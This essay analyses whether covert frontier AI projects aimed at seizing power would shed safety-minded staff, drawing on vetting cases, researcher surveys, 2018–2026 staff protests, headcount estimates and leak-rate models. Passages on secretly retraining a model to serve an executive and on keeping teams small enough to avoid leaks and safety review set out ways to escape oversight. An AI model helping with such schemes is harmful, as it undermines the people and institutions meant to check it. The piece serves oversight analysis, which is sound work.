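Vetting can wrongly exclude a talented scientist, as it did J. Robert Oppenheimer. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons programme, suspended the clearance he had held since the war. Its charges included his opposition to building the hydrogen bomb. After a hearing in the spring of 1954, a three-member board found that he was loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four votes to one, a day before the clearance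 was due to expire.

Oppenheimer had given the government some grounds for distrust. He had lied to security officers during the war about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, and the commission's majority said it based its decision on his character and associations, not on his views about the bomb. But the hearing had examined at length his advice as a government consultant. Other scientists could reasonably conclude that unwelcome technical advice might count against them. Nobody can say how much advice the government lost as a result. In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

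Vetting has also cleared people who later revealed secrets. Edward Snowden had a Top Secret clearance and had worked for the CIA before he gave journalists a huge collection of NSA documents in 2013. He said he acted because he thought the agency's mass surveillance was wrong. Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Air National Guard, posted secret documents in an online chat group, apparently to impress his friends. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 to 1994 and passed two lie-detector tests during that time.

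Of these three, Snowden is the closest to an objector in a covert AI project. He was cleared largely on the basis of his past, before he learned the things that his decision to leak depended on. Continuous vetting, which now produces more than 100,000 alerts every three months according to Czyz, would not solve this problem. It searches records for signs such as arrests and debts, and a change of mind would not appear in those records.

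Quick checks also miss ordinary problems. Of the 486 people the Defense Department refused a clearance in 2017, 165 had already received a temporary one. Of those 165, 151 had hidden a problem that investigators found only later.

### Why lawful projects vet their staff

An AI company still has reason to vet people. A spy like Klaus Fuchs in an AI laboratory might be able to steal a finished model instead of plans. Anthropic told investors in 2026 that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there, and that foreign states or competitors might pressure its staff.

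Vetting can also make an AI system safer. An employee who can switch off a model's safeguards could do so for a foreign government, and a thief might run a stolen model without any of the precautions its makers had planned. A project with no vetting would keep all its safety researchers but could lose control of its model through sabotage or theft.

Some laws make careful checks harder. In California, where most frontier AI companies have their headquarters, an employer that commissions certain background reports has to tell the applicant what the inquiry covers and offer a copy of the report. Just Security cites testimony that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company can't safely show a suspected spy what it knows. It suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and only advise the company on whether to grant access.

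An outsider can therefore infer very little about an AI project's purpose from strict vetting alone. The vetting questions are more informative. Checks for debts, false identities and foreign pressure fit a fear of theft, especially if they are strictest for people who can copy the model. Questions about whether an applicant has ever criticised an employer, or would report a colleague's crime to the authorities, have much less to do with theft. The treatment of people who fail is also informative. The US clearance system gives them written reasons and a chance to contest the decision, sometimes at a hearing. The head of a covert project could not safely let an outsider review such a case.

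## Whether safety-minded researchers would be the ones to object

Whether loyalty screening would make a covert project's staff less concerned about safety depends on who would object. The third link of the argument holds only if concern about AI safety predicts, better than other traits do, who would refuse, resign or disclose on learning that a project was illegitimate. If objectors are mostly people who hate war or respect the law, a covert project would lose them from every team, and its safety team would shrink no faster than the rest.

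Most people would presumably refuse to help overthrow a government, whatever they think about AI. The link between safety-mindedness and refusal still matters, because the few who agree become the staff. Suppose a company has 100 safety-minded researchers and 900 others. If 99% of the safety-minded and 95% of the others refuse, the project can recruit one safety-minded researcher and 45 others. Safety-minded researchers make up 10% of the company but only about 2% of the potential recruits. The refusal rates differ by only four percentage points, which a survey would struggle to detect.

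### What researchers say they would do

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The team wrote to 3,030 of them in autumn 2019, and 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions. Each respondent gave an opinion on two of three military uses of AI. Those who opposed a use then said what they would do if their own organisation took it up.

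| Military use of AI | Average opinion, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support) | Strongly opposed | Opponents who would do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% | Under 1% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% | 4% |
| Logistics | 0.5 | 6% | 8% |

Of those who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid the project and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. As a share of all respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Respondents risked nothing by answering, and threatening to resign is much easier than resigning. They were also more likely to work at universities than the people who didn't reply, so many of them may never face the choice.

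The survey described AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, and 68% of respondents wanted the field to give it a higher priority. If wanting this makes someone safety-minded, then most of the field is safety-minded, and losing those people would be much like losing researchers in general. The third link depends on a narrower group, such as people who would delay their own project over a safety problem.

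The main analysis doesn't test whether people who cared more about safety were also readier to protest. The closest result is that researchers who gave safety a higher priority were more likely to want institutions to discuss the ethics of a paper before releasing it. This preference is a sign of caution, but it might also make them more comfortable than their colleagues with keeping research secret.

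People in industry seemed less inclined to protest. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey of AI professionals at US companies, run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). About 4,000 people received the survey and 160 (4%) replied. Of these, 38% felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. CSET later noted that only 7% felt extremely negative.

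Aiken and colleagues also showed each respondent one of five hypothetical contracts. Respondents were more willing to work for the Pentagon on predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States (86%) than on headsets that would make American soldiers more effective in battle (42%), but only about 20 people saw each of these two contracts. Across all five, resigning and protesting in public were among the least popular responses.

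The two surveys' results differ partly because a weapon that kills without human approval is much more alarming than a headset. Willingness to object depends heavily on what the project is for, and neither survey asked about anything as extreme as seizing power. Both also predate ChatGPT, as does a 2021 RAND survey of software engineers that CSET compared with its own.

Only 17% of the industry respondents always knew who was funding their work. This matters for covert projects because people can't object to a purpose they don't know about.

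### The Google protest of 2018

Google had a contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to recognise objects in images. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues the following year, 59% of researchers supported that decision and 9% opposed it.

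The signature count doesn't show which teams the protesters came from. Bloomberg reported at the time that nine infrastructure engineers in Google's cloud business had refused to build a security feature the company needed for sensitive military work. Their complaint had little to do with AI safety. Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, also employed few safety researchers in 2018. Even if all of them had signed, they would have been a small part of the 3,000.

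Maven therefore shows that a company can face a serious revolt with hardly any safety staff involved, but not whether safety staff were more or less likely than their colleagues to join.

### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned, and he was back within a week.

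One signatory was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman. He jointly led the Superalignment team, which worked on ways to control AI systems more capable than people. So few employees refused to sign that safety staff as a group are unlikely to have acted differently from their colleagues.

This is some evidence against the third link, because the board had the authority to oversee Altman and the staff sided with him against it. But the board had explained so little that employees could reasonably think the board, not Altman, was behaving badly. They also had money at stake, since a planned sale of staff shares valued the company at about $86 billion. The letter shows how quickly a staff can unite behind a leader whom the overseers distrust, but it doesn't prove that they would have followed Altman into something they knew was illegitimate.

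Over the following months, safety staff began to leave. William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, describes a discussion about the company's new safety framework in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024). In that discussion, a senior executive asked whether staff could imagine wanting to release a system in the highest risk category. Saunders and several others argued that OpenAI should promise not to release such systems unless the risk could be reduced, and the company made such a promise. By the time he wrote, many or all of those who had spoken up had left.

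Jan Leike, the other leader of the Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had come second to new products. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune that August that the staff working on the risks of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, and nearly all of the seven who gave their names had worked on safety, alignment or governance.

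That is a large share for such a small part of the workforce. But the letter was about the dangers of AI, and people who study those dangers are the most likely to write such a letter. The events of 2024 are good evidence that safety staff will resign and speak out over what they see as recklessness, but weaker evidence about how they would respond to a plan to seize power.

### The Pentagon disputes of 2026

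In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to drop limits on military use of their models. Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". By 27 February, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The Decoder's early count was 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported a total of nearly 900 by 10 March.

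The people who resigned came from several kinds of team. Caitlin Kalinowski, who left OpenAI over the dispute, had led its hardware and robotics work. Google signed its own Pentagon contract in April. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent it (Fortune (2026)), and then resigned. OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) identifies him as a safety researcher and attributes his resignation to ethical concerns and his failed attempts to get safeguards.

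Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, left DeepMind in October. She objected to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Biddle contrasts her with researchers who quit because they feared that AI might turn against humanity, but her resignation letter also called the race to deploy AI agents a terrible idea. The BBC spoke to several other DeepMind workers who had recently resigned or were involved in the backlash, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

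These cases support the objection that people often protest out of concern for peace or civil liberties. Even Turner, whose job was AI safety, objected to what people might do with a working system. But the third link depends less on why safety researchers object than on how often they do, because a covert project would lose Turner's skills whether he left over killer robots or misalignment.

Other people with the same concerns stayed. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, defended the company's Pentagon deal in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. He considers harm to democracy one of the most important risks of AI, partly because AI agents could replace officials who might leak or refuse an illegal order. He would have preferred OpenAI to stay out of weapons and spying, but he thought the deal gave it a chance to build and test safeguards against mass surveillance.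 One reader replied that people who align AI systems with their owners should quit.

### Dissent over safety in 2026

Other researchers objected over safety itself. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers who built safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week of each other in February. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues still there endorsed his concerns. Nikitas (2026), writing for HuffPost Greece, listed Coxon and nine other researchers who had resigned with warnings about AI.

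Concern also reached beyond the people who left. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed a petition called "pacing the frontier". Probably not all of them worked on safety teams.

On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported that they belonged to its safety team and had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (summarised in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI told CBS News that they had broken the trust essential to its work (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The three say that the company punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question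 the company's commitment to safety*).

Whether or not the allegation is true, the case gives some support to the idea that safety staff are harder to keep in a secretive organisation, although three people are a very small sample. Either the three safety researchers leaked inside information, which is what the head of a covert project would most fear, or their company removed them for speaking up.

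News coverage probably exaggerates the share of protesters who work on safety, because a safety researcher who quits with a warning is more likely to make headlines than a database engineer who quits for the same reason. But safety staff are a minority, so even equal numbers of protesters would mean a much higher rate among them. If 200 of a company's 4,000 employees worked on safety and five people from each group resigned in protest, the rate would be 2.5% for safety staff and 0.13% for everyone else.

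It can also be hard to tell why someone left. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had voiced support for Anthropic's position on military use, and in August 2026 he left to launch a startup with several colleagues. Current and former DeepMind staff told Fortune (2026) that people had recently left the laboratory for several reasons, including generous offers from competitors and low morale. A list of objectors that included everyone like Dean would be nearly useless, because many of them may have left for reasons other than objection.

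### Why some safety-minded people would stay

A safety-minded researcher might support a secret project out of fear that someone worse will build the same thing first. Saunders imagines himself as a physicist in the 1940s and thinks many people like those in effective altruism, a movement where concern about AI risk is common, would have joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns and then built their own frontier models.

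A researcher who followed Saunders's own principles would be a poor recruit for a covert project. Saunders thinks developers should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can for dangerous decisions, check whether their rival is really close, and decide in advance when they would stop racing. He also treats being denied information as a warning sign, and leaving as the safest default when someone can no longer uphold their principles. A researcher who asked only whether the rival would be worse might stay, especially if the project's head controlled what the staff knew about the rival.

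Money can also silence people. Saunders had planned to leave OpenAI quietly, but then received an exit agreement under which departing staff could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. Current employees didn't know about these agreements. Kokotajlo refused to sign his, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI dropped the threat after it became public.

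Very high pay may have the opposite effect on the most sought-after researchers, because they can easily find another job. Curi reports that some have received packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and still criticise their employers openly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some of these researchers had criticised. Researchers with this much influence can often change a lawful company without leaving it.

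Many likely objectors may also have left before a covert project begins. If half of a safety team has resigned over earlier disputes, the half that remains is probably more willing to compromise. A project that grew out of such a company might face fewer objections from safety staff than the events of 2024 would suggest. It would still be short of safety-minded people, but mainly because of the earlier resignations rather than secrecy.

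### Whom the law protects

Safety staff in California have a whistleblower protection that many of their colleagues lack, which gives them an added reason to speak up. The state's frontier AI act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally.

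An engineer on another team who notices the same danger doesn't get this protection. The act makes safety staff safer to listen to and harder to punish, which gives the head of a covert project another reason to avoid hiring them. Protecting every employee would be an easy way to reduce this side effect.

Older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime to a government agency. An engineer who discovered a plan to seize power would have some protection, whatever their job. Employees who reported dangers that broke no law used to lack this protection, which is why the signatories of the 2024 letter said that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough. These protections don't help much if the officials who would receive the report are part of the plan.

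European Union whistleblower protections cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. Americans with security clearances can take complaints to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but they can face prosecution if they give classified documents to a newspaper.

The California laws mainly protect reports to the authorities or within the company, so someone who goes to a journalist or an outside safety group takes a much bigger risk. The 2024 letter asked companies to accept public disclosure when other channels had failed, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. OpenAI has since published a policy on raising concerns, but the October dismissals show that it still fires people for sharing sensitive information without authorisation.

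The three researchers argued that their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to speak, and OpenAI responded to this claim in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues more broadly that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Fear of dismissal could lead safety staff to keep quiet and stay, which would make them look more loyal than they are.

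### How much weight the link can bear

The evidence moderately supports the idea that safety staff would be the ones to object. They are heavily overrepresented among public objectors, and someone who gives up a career over a weak safety framework is unlikely to accept a coup. But most of their protests were about risk, so nobody knows whether they would object to an illegitimate project more often than a civil libertarian on the cloud team would.

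There is very little evidence on whether safety-minded people in other teams would be the ones to object, because reports of protests usually give job titles and not opinions. A researcher could learn more by comparing the earlier papers and posts of people who publicly signed the 2026 letters with those of colleagues who didn't sign.

The head of a covert project might exclude safety staff even if they were no more likely than others to object. The resignations and dismissals since 2024 give reason to suspect that a safety researcher will cause trouble, and turning one away would do the project less harm than a leak. This suspicion would fall on people with safety work on their CVs, so an engineer who worries about misalignment but has never worked on it could go unnoticed. The project might therefore lose most of its safety expertise but still include some people who share the concern.

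## How many people a covert frontier AI project would need

A larger covert project is riskier because each additional person might be an objector. In the earlier vetting example, a team of 50 chosen from the people who passed the strict loyalty test had a 44% chance of including an objector. The chance would be 11% for a team of 10 and more than 99% for a team of 300. The head of a tiny project could skip the test and rely on old friends, but few people have enough friends who can train AI models to fill a team of 300.

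Outsiders can't count the staff of an undiscovered project, but some AI developers publish the names of the people who worked on their models. These lists give a rough idea of how many people the work takes when it isn't secret.

### What contributor lists show

The longest lists compared here come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) names about 270 people in research and engineering and 48 in business and compliance. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published three months later, names about 465 and 126, respectively. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) credits 43 people with a South Korean model that had government support. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Lialikova, Taekina and colleagues, 2026) credits 36 with a smaller model from the Russian company Yandex.

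| Source | Technical staff | Business and compliance |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | About 465, not divided by function | 126 |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | About 270, not divided by function | 48 |
| Baek and colleagues | 20 on data, 18 on the model, 2 on computing infrastructure | 3 |
| Lialikova and colleagues | 17 on data and model development, 8 on architecture, 8 on evaluation, 3 on infrastructure for running the model | No heading |

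Data work takes many people. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists its core contributors on data under three stages of training, with 11, 17 and 30 names. Many people worked on more than one stage, so the 58 entries name only 35 people, and adding up the lists would overstate the size of the data team by about two thirds.

None of the four lists in the table has a heading for security or safety. Other employees may have done that work without credit, or the developers may have done little of it. A model needs data and computers to run, but not security or safety work, so a project head who wanted as few staff as possible would find security and safety staff easier to cut than data or infrastructure staff.

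Contributor lists overcount the people a project needs because companies are generous with credit. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) credits seven lawyers and many people who wrote the blog post. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a Chinese model, lists 48 core contributors separately from a longer list of other contributors. The number of core contributors is probably closer to the number of people who were hard to replace.

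The length of DeepSeek's list also seems to depend more on the company than on the task. DeepSeek credited almost twice as many people in September as in June, although the September model was compact. Six names moved from research and engineering to business and compliance between the two lists, so the division between functions is loose too.

The lists also leave people out. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) has a separate heading for data annotators, who label examples for training. The company's two later lists have no such heading, and the outside testers of DeepSeek-V4 were thanked but not listed. No list includes the people who made the chips, built the data centres or wrote the free software that every laboratory uses. The people listed can also be hard to trace. According to *Seed1.8 Model Card* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), some of the names on its list are aliases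 that staff use inside the company.

Staff turnover adds to the number of people who know about a project. DeepSeek marked ten people on its June list as having left, and seven more people on that list had left by September. Former employees remember what they worked on, so the risk of a leak depends on everyone who has ever known the secret.

Judging by the lists, a laboratory near the frontier probably has several hundred people working on a model, perhaps 50 of whom are central to it. The teams of about 40 built less capable models. DeepSeek, with hundreds of people, acknowledges that its model still trails the leading closed ones on the hardest tasks.

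### Why retraining GPT-4 takes so few people

OpenAI staff gave a much lower number in an April 2025 company video. Sam Altman asked colleagues who had built GPT-4.5 how small a team could now retrain GPT-4, then two years old. One of them, Alex Paino, guessed five to ten people. GPT-4 had taken hundreds. Another, Daniel Selsam, said that knowing something is possible makes it much easier to do.

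The small team would also have had OpenAI's computers, training software and prepared data, and would have known which methods worked and which had wasted months. Paino's guess therefore excludes most of the people whose work made such a small team possible, so it is little help in estimating what ten engineers could do from scratch.

A team at the frontier doesn't know in advance which methods will work, so it has to try many ideas and abandon most of them. A larger training run can also expose faults that never appeared in a smaller one. The team needs more kinds of expertise because it can't predict which kind the next problem will require.

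The number of people needed to build a model of any fixed ability falls over time, but the number needed to stay ahead of competitors may not. A covert project that had to beat every competitor would still need a large staff, while one that could achieve its aim with a model a year or two behind the best might need very few people if they had the right tools.

### Three kinds of covert project

The argument about covert projects tends to assume a **hidden laboratory** that trains its own frontier model from the start. Judging by the lists, it would need several hundred people. Some could work without knowing the aim, as most of the Manhattan Project's workforce did, but the aim would be hard to hide from the researchers who decide how the model should behave. At least several dozen people would therefore probably know it, and the head of the project would have to worry that some of them might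 object.

A hidden laboratory would also need an enormous amount of computing power, and the chips, buildings and electricity would all come from suppliers. An overseer is therefore more likely to notice the computers than the staff.

A **hidden team inside an open company** needs far fewer people, because it can use models, data and software that colleagues built for ordinary products. Retraining an existing model to secretly serve the chief executive might take 5 people or 50, depending on how much the team had to change and whether it had to invent new methods. Paino's estimate fits this situation best, since the team would already have the company's tools.

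The head would have to screen only the hidden team for loyalty, not the rest of the company. The company could still employ excellent safety researchers, who might have made the original model safer. But they would not have checked the hidden team's changes unless they noticed the model behaving differently or someone using a lot of computing power without explanation.

The third possibility is **misuse of a finished model**. Hundreds of people build a model in good faith, and then a few with enough access use it to seize power. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) quotes the philosopher M Dentith, who makes a similar point about conspiracies in general. A conspiracy may look large even though only a few participants know its aim, and some may not even realise they are taking part.

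Misuse of a finished model is the strongest counterexample to the argument about covert projects. Nobody has to screen the builders for loyalty, because they aren't doing anything they would object to. The safety-minded researchers stay, test the model and argue for delays as usual. The finished model is then no more likely to be misaligned than any other from the same company, even if the people who misuse it are few, loyal and careless, but it is dangerous because it will do what they ask.

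The counterexample is limited in two ways. First, a model trained to refuse illegal requests may refuse to help with a coup. The people misusing it would then have to become a hidden team, doing the delicate work of altering the model without the company's safety staff. Second, they might want to keep improving the model after taking power, but by then its original builders would know what had happened and could leave.

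An assessor should therefore find out which kind of project a warning describes. The argument applies most fully to a hidden laboratory. It applies to a hidden team only to the extent that the team changes the model, and it hardly applies to people who misuse a model without changing it.

### How long a group can keep a secret

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a simple model of how the size of a group affects its chance of exposure. The paper's main aim was to show that some popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, would need too many people to keep quiet. The chance that a secret has leaked after t years is

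L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N]).

N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is each person's chance of giving it away in a year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that all N people keep the secret for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one doesn't. The formula uses that chance as the average number of leaks per year and gives the chance of at least one leak by time t.

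Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders had exposed: the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed; the US Public Health Service's decision to leave Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treatment for syphilis; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. Taking 30,000 people and six years for the surveillance programme gives the lowest rate, about 4 leaks per million people per year (p = 4.09 × 10⁻⁶). Taking 500 people and six years for the FBI gives the highest, about 245 per million (p = 2.45 × 10⁻⁴).

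The table applies both rates to a group of 50, about the size of a large hidden team, and to a group of 2,000, about the size of a whole company.

| | 50 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Two years, lowest leak rate | 0.04% | 1.6% |
| Two years, highest leak rate | 2.4% | 54% |
| Ten years, lowest leak rate | 0.2% | 7.8% |
| Ten years, highest leak rate | 11% | 98% |

The smaller group is much safer at either leak rate, but the rate matters as much as the size. At the lowest rate, 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure, compared with only about 20 people at the highest rate.

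### Why the leak rate is little more than a guess

Robbins (2017) objects in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that three cases are far too few and that the headcounts are guesses. The 30,000 people counted for the surveillance programme are the entire staff of the National Security Agency. If only 300 people knew about the programme, the same calculation would give a leak rate 100 times higher. Grimes deliberately chose large headcounts to be generous to the conspirators. A reader called the values unsupportable in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016).

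Hagen points out a bias in the other direction. Grimes could only use secrets that came out, and nobody knows how many never did. If most secrets last, the true leak rate could be much lower than the three scandals suggest. The scandals also differ in kind. The Tuskegee study, for example, was hardly a secret in the usual sense, because researchers had published it in medical journals. The people who exposed the scandals weren't conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst discovered other people's misconduct at the FBI laboratory and exposed it. A model that counts only conspirators would therefore leave out colleagues who might discover the secret.

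Robbins also found an error in the mathematics. In the original paper, the chance that a shrinking group had already been exposed went down over time, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction*, and the results for groups of constant size did not change.

The formula is also flawed for very large groups. The part in square brackets can't exceed 1, so the chance of a leak in the first year never rises above 63%, however many people know. The result also depends on the unit of time. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) worked in weeks and calculated that a plot involving 2.1 million telecoms workers would have an even chance of exposure after 5 weeks. The same calculation in years gives about 36 weeks. For a group of 50, the choice of unit makes almost no difference.

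For a covert AI project, the assumption that everyone is equally likely to leak is a bigger problem. Suppose 49 members of a team of 50 would never talk, and the other, an objector, has a 50% chance of leaking in any year. The average leak rate is then 1% per person per year, about 40 times Grimes's highest estimate, but whether the project stays secret depends almost entirely on whether the team includes that one person. Two of Grimes's three cases also come from security and law enforcement agencies, where, as Robbins notes, secrecy is part of the job and people who break it face serious consequences. AI engineers with other job offers may be more willing to talk.

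A leak doesn't always stop a project. Hagen discusses an argument by the philosopher David Coady that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy and can succeed even if they are exposed later. People may also dismiss a true story as a rumour. An overseer therefore can't assume that a dangerous project would have become known by now, or that a leak would come early enough to help.

### What AI agents change

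By late 2026, AI agents write most of the code at the leading laboratories, which should reduce the number of people a project needs. The reduction depends on how much of the work is coding. Suppose a team of 300 spends 40% of its time writing code, and agents take over 90% of that. The team saves 36% of its labour and still needs 192 people. If agents could take over 90% of all the work, it would need only 30.

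Agents can also coordinate some work among themselves. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a system in which a lead agent assigns tasks to other agents, then reviews and tests the combined result. In preliminary tests on rebuilding computer programs, teams of agents given eight hours met the target in 30% of attempts, compared with 20% for a single agent. On a harder set of software tasks, teams scored 33% after 20 hours and a single agent scored 28%. These gains are useful, but teams still failed most attempts to rebuild a program, which left plenty of work for people.

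Better agents may also lead laboratories to attempt more. DeepSeek credited far more people in September 2026 than in June, even as agents were spreading through the industry. The head of a covert project would have a strong reason to find out how small its staff could be, but a company with plenty of money has little reason to do so, so the increase is weak evidence about how many people DeepSeek needed.

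If the minimum falls to a few dozen, the head of a covert project could choose each person individually. A smaller pool of talent would also matter less, since even a small pool may contain 30 very good engineers. That would weaken the second link of the argument. But a team of 30 could easily have no experienced safety researcher. Whether AI systems could replace human safety review is a separate question.

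AI agents also make the number of employees less useful to overseers. A training run that needs fewer people may still need as many chips, so computing power will probably remain easier to track than staff. A regulator could ask a company how many people can start a large training run, how many can change a model after its release, and who else can see what they did. The regulator could then judge how many people would have to agree before someone could misuse the model, regardless of how many helped build it. Very small numbers would not prove bad intent, because a company worried about theft has good reason to limit access.

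## How small, loyal groups decide

The fourth link of the argument is that the small, loyal group running a covert project makes worse decisions. Its members may sincerely agree because the head chose people who think alike. They may have doubts but keep quiet out of fear. Or they may try to gain favor by telling the head what the head wants to hear.

Fear, shared belief and flattery look the same from outside, since everyone supports the plan. A private conversation could reveal the difference, because a frightened engineer knows about the fault, one who shares the head's beliefs has never suspected it, and a flatterer may not have looked. The remedies also differ. An anonymous reporting channel helps frightened staff, but not a group in which nobody has doubts to report.

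### Why flattery pays

Prendergast (1993) argues in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that workers may flatter a boss even when the boss would prefer the truth. Bosses who can't check a worker's findings may compare them with their own impressions instead. This makes some sense, because a worker who has studied the problem should agree with a well-informed boss more often than a worker who guessed.

Suppose a question has two equally likely answers. The boss's impression is right 80% of the time, a careful researcher is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The two will agree 74% of the time, while a researcher who tossed a coin would agree with the boss only 50% of the time. Paying researchers for agreeing with the boss therefore rewards careful work, but only until they find out what the boss thinks and can agree every time without doing any work.

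Even a careful researcher now has a reason to hide results that contradict the boss. When the two disagree, the researcher is right 69% of the time, but the pay system discourages reporting those disagreements. A boss who followed honest reports would be right 90% of the time, while one who hears only their own view repeated stays at 80%. This repetition also makes the boss too confident, because an answer that two people had reached independently would be right 97% of the time.

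Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, add that firms can limit favouritism by making pay less sensitive to performance and by allocating rewards through bureaucratic rules. The head of a covert project could pay fixed salaries, but the largest reward, a position after the project succeeds, would still depend on the head's favour.

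Small lies can also grow. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Putkaradze, 2024) models a dictator who sets a target, such as a level of grain production, and corrects any shortfall he can see. Suppose production is 10 units short and his advisers hide 6, so he corrects for only 4. If production later falls 20 short and they hide 15, he sees 5 and thinks little has changed. An adviser who suddenly told the truth would have to explain the other 15, so the lie is hard to take back. In the model, the dictator has good control for a few months to a year. The country then deteriorates over many years while he believes things are going reasonably well.

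Putkaradze compares the model with Soviet grain production between 1928 and 1940. But the growth of deception is mostly an assumption, so the model can't prove that advisers behave this way. The system is more stable in a variant where a competent adviser can quietly reduce the lie when results are close to the target. An engineer who reported a doubtful safety test as a pass would face a similar choice about whether to correct the record.

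### The Bay of Pigs

In 1971 the psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for the tendency of close groups to drift towards agreement instead of testing their plans. One of his main examples was the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, in which about 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained and directed by the CIA, landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

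The CIA first planned to build up guerrilla groups inside Cuba, but in late 1960 it switched to a landing. Aides to Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, judged that neither plan could overthrow Castro. According to History News Network, there is no evidence that Bissell passed this on when he briefed President-elect John F. Kennedy.

The planners first chose a landing site near the town of Trinidad, where a beaten force could have escaped into the mountains. The State Department thought seizing a town would attract too much attention, so the planners moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, which was surrounded by swamp. Kennedy and his senior officials still believed the exiles could turn to guerrilla warfare if the landing failed, which made a sudden disaster seem unlikely. The military chiefs had preferred Trinidad, but apparently nobody told the senior civilians about this preference.

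Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's inspector general, investigated the failure and put much of the blame on how the planners had used secrecy. His book *The Real CIA* (Kirkpatrick, 1968) explains that they worked outside the agency's normal structure and so lost much of the expertise available in Washington. The same people processed the intelligence, planned the operation, persuaded the president to approve it and ran it. The president received hardly any staff papers and no evaluation studies. Bissell was counting on the landing to set off an uprising. But according to the National Security Archive (2026), Kirkpatrick's official report found that the CIA had no intelligence that Cubans would join in significant numbers.

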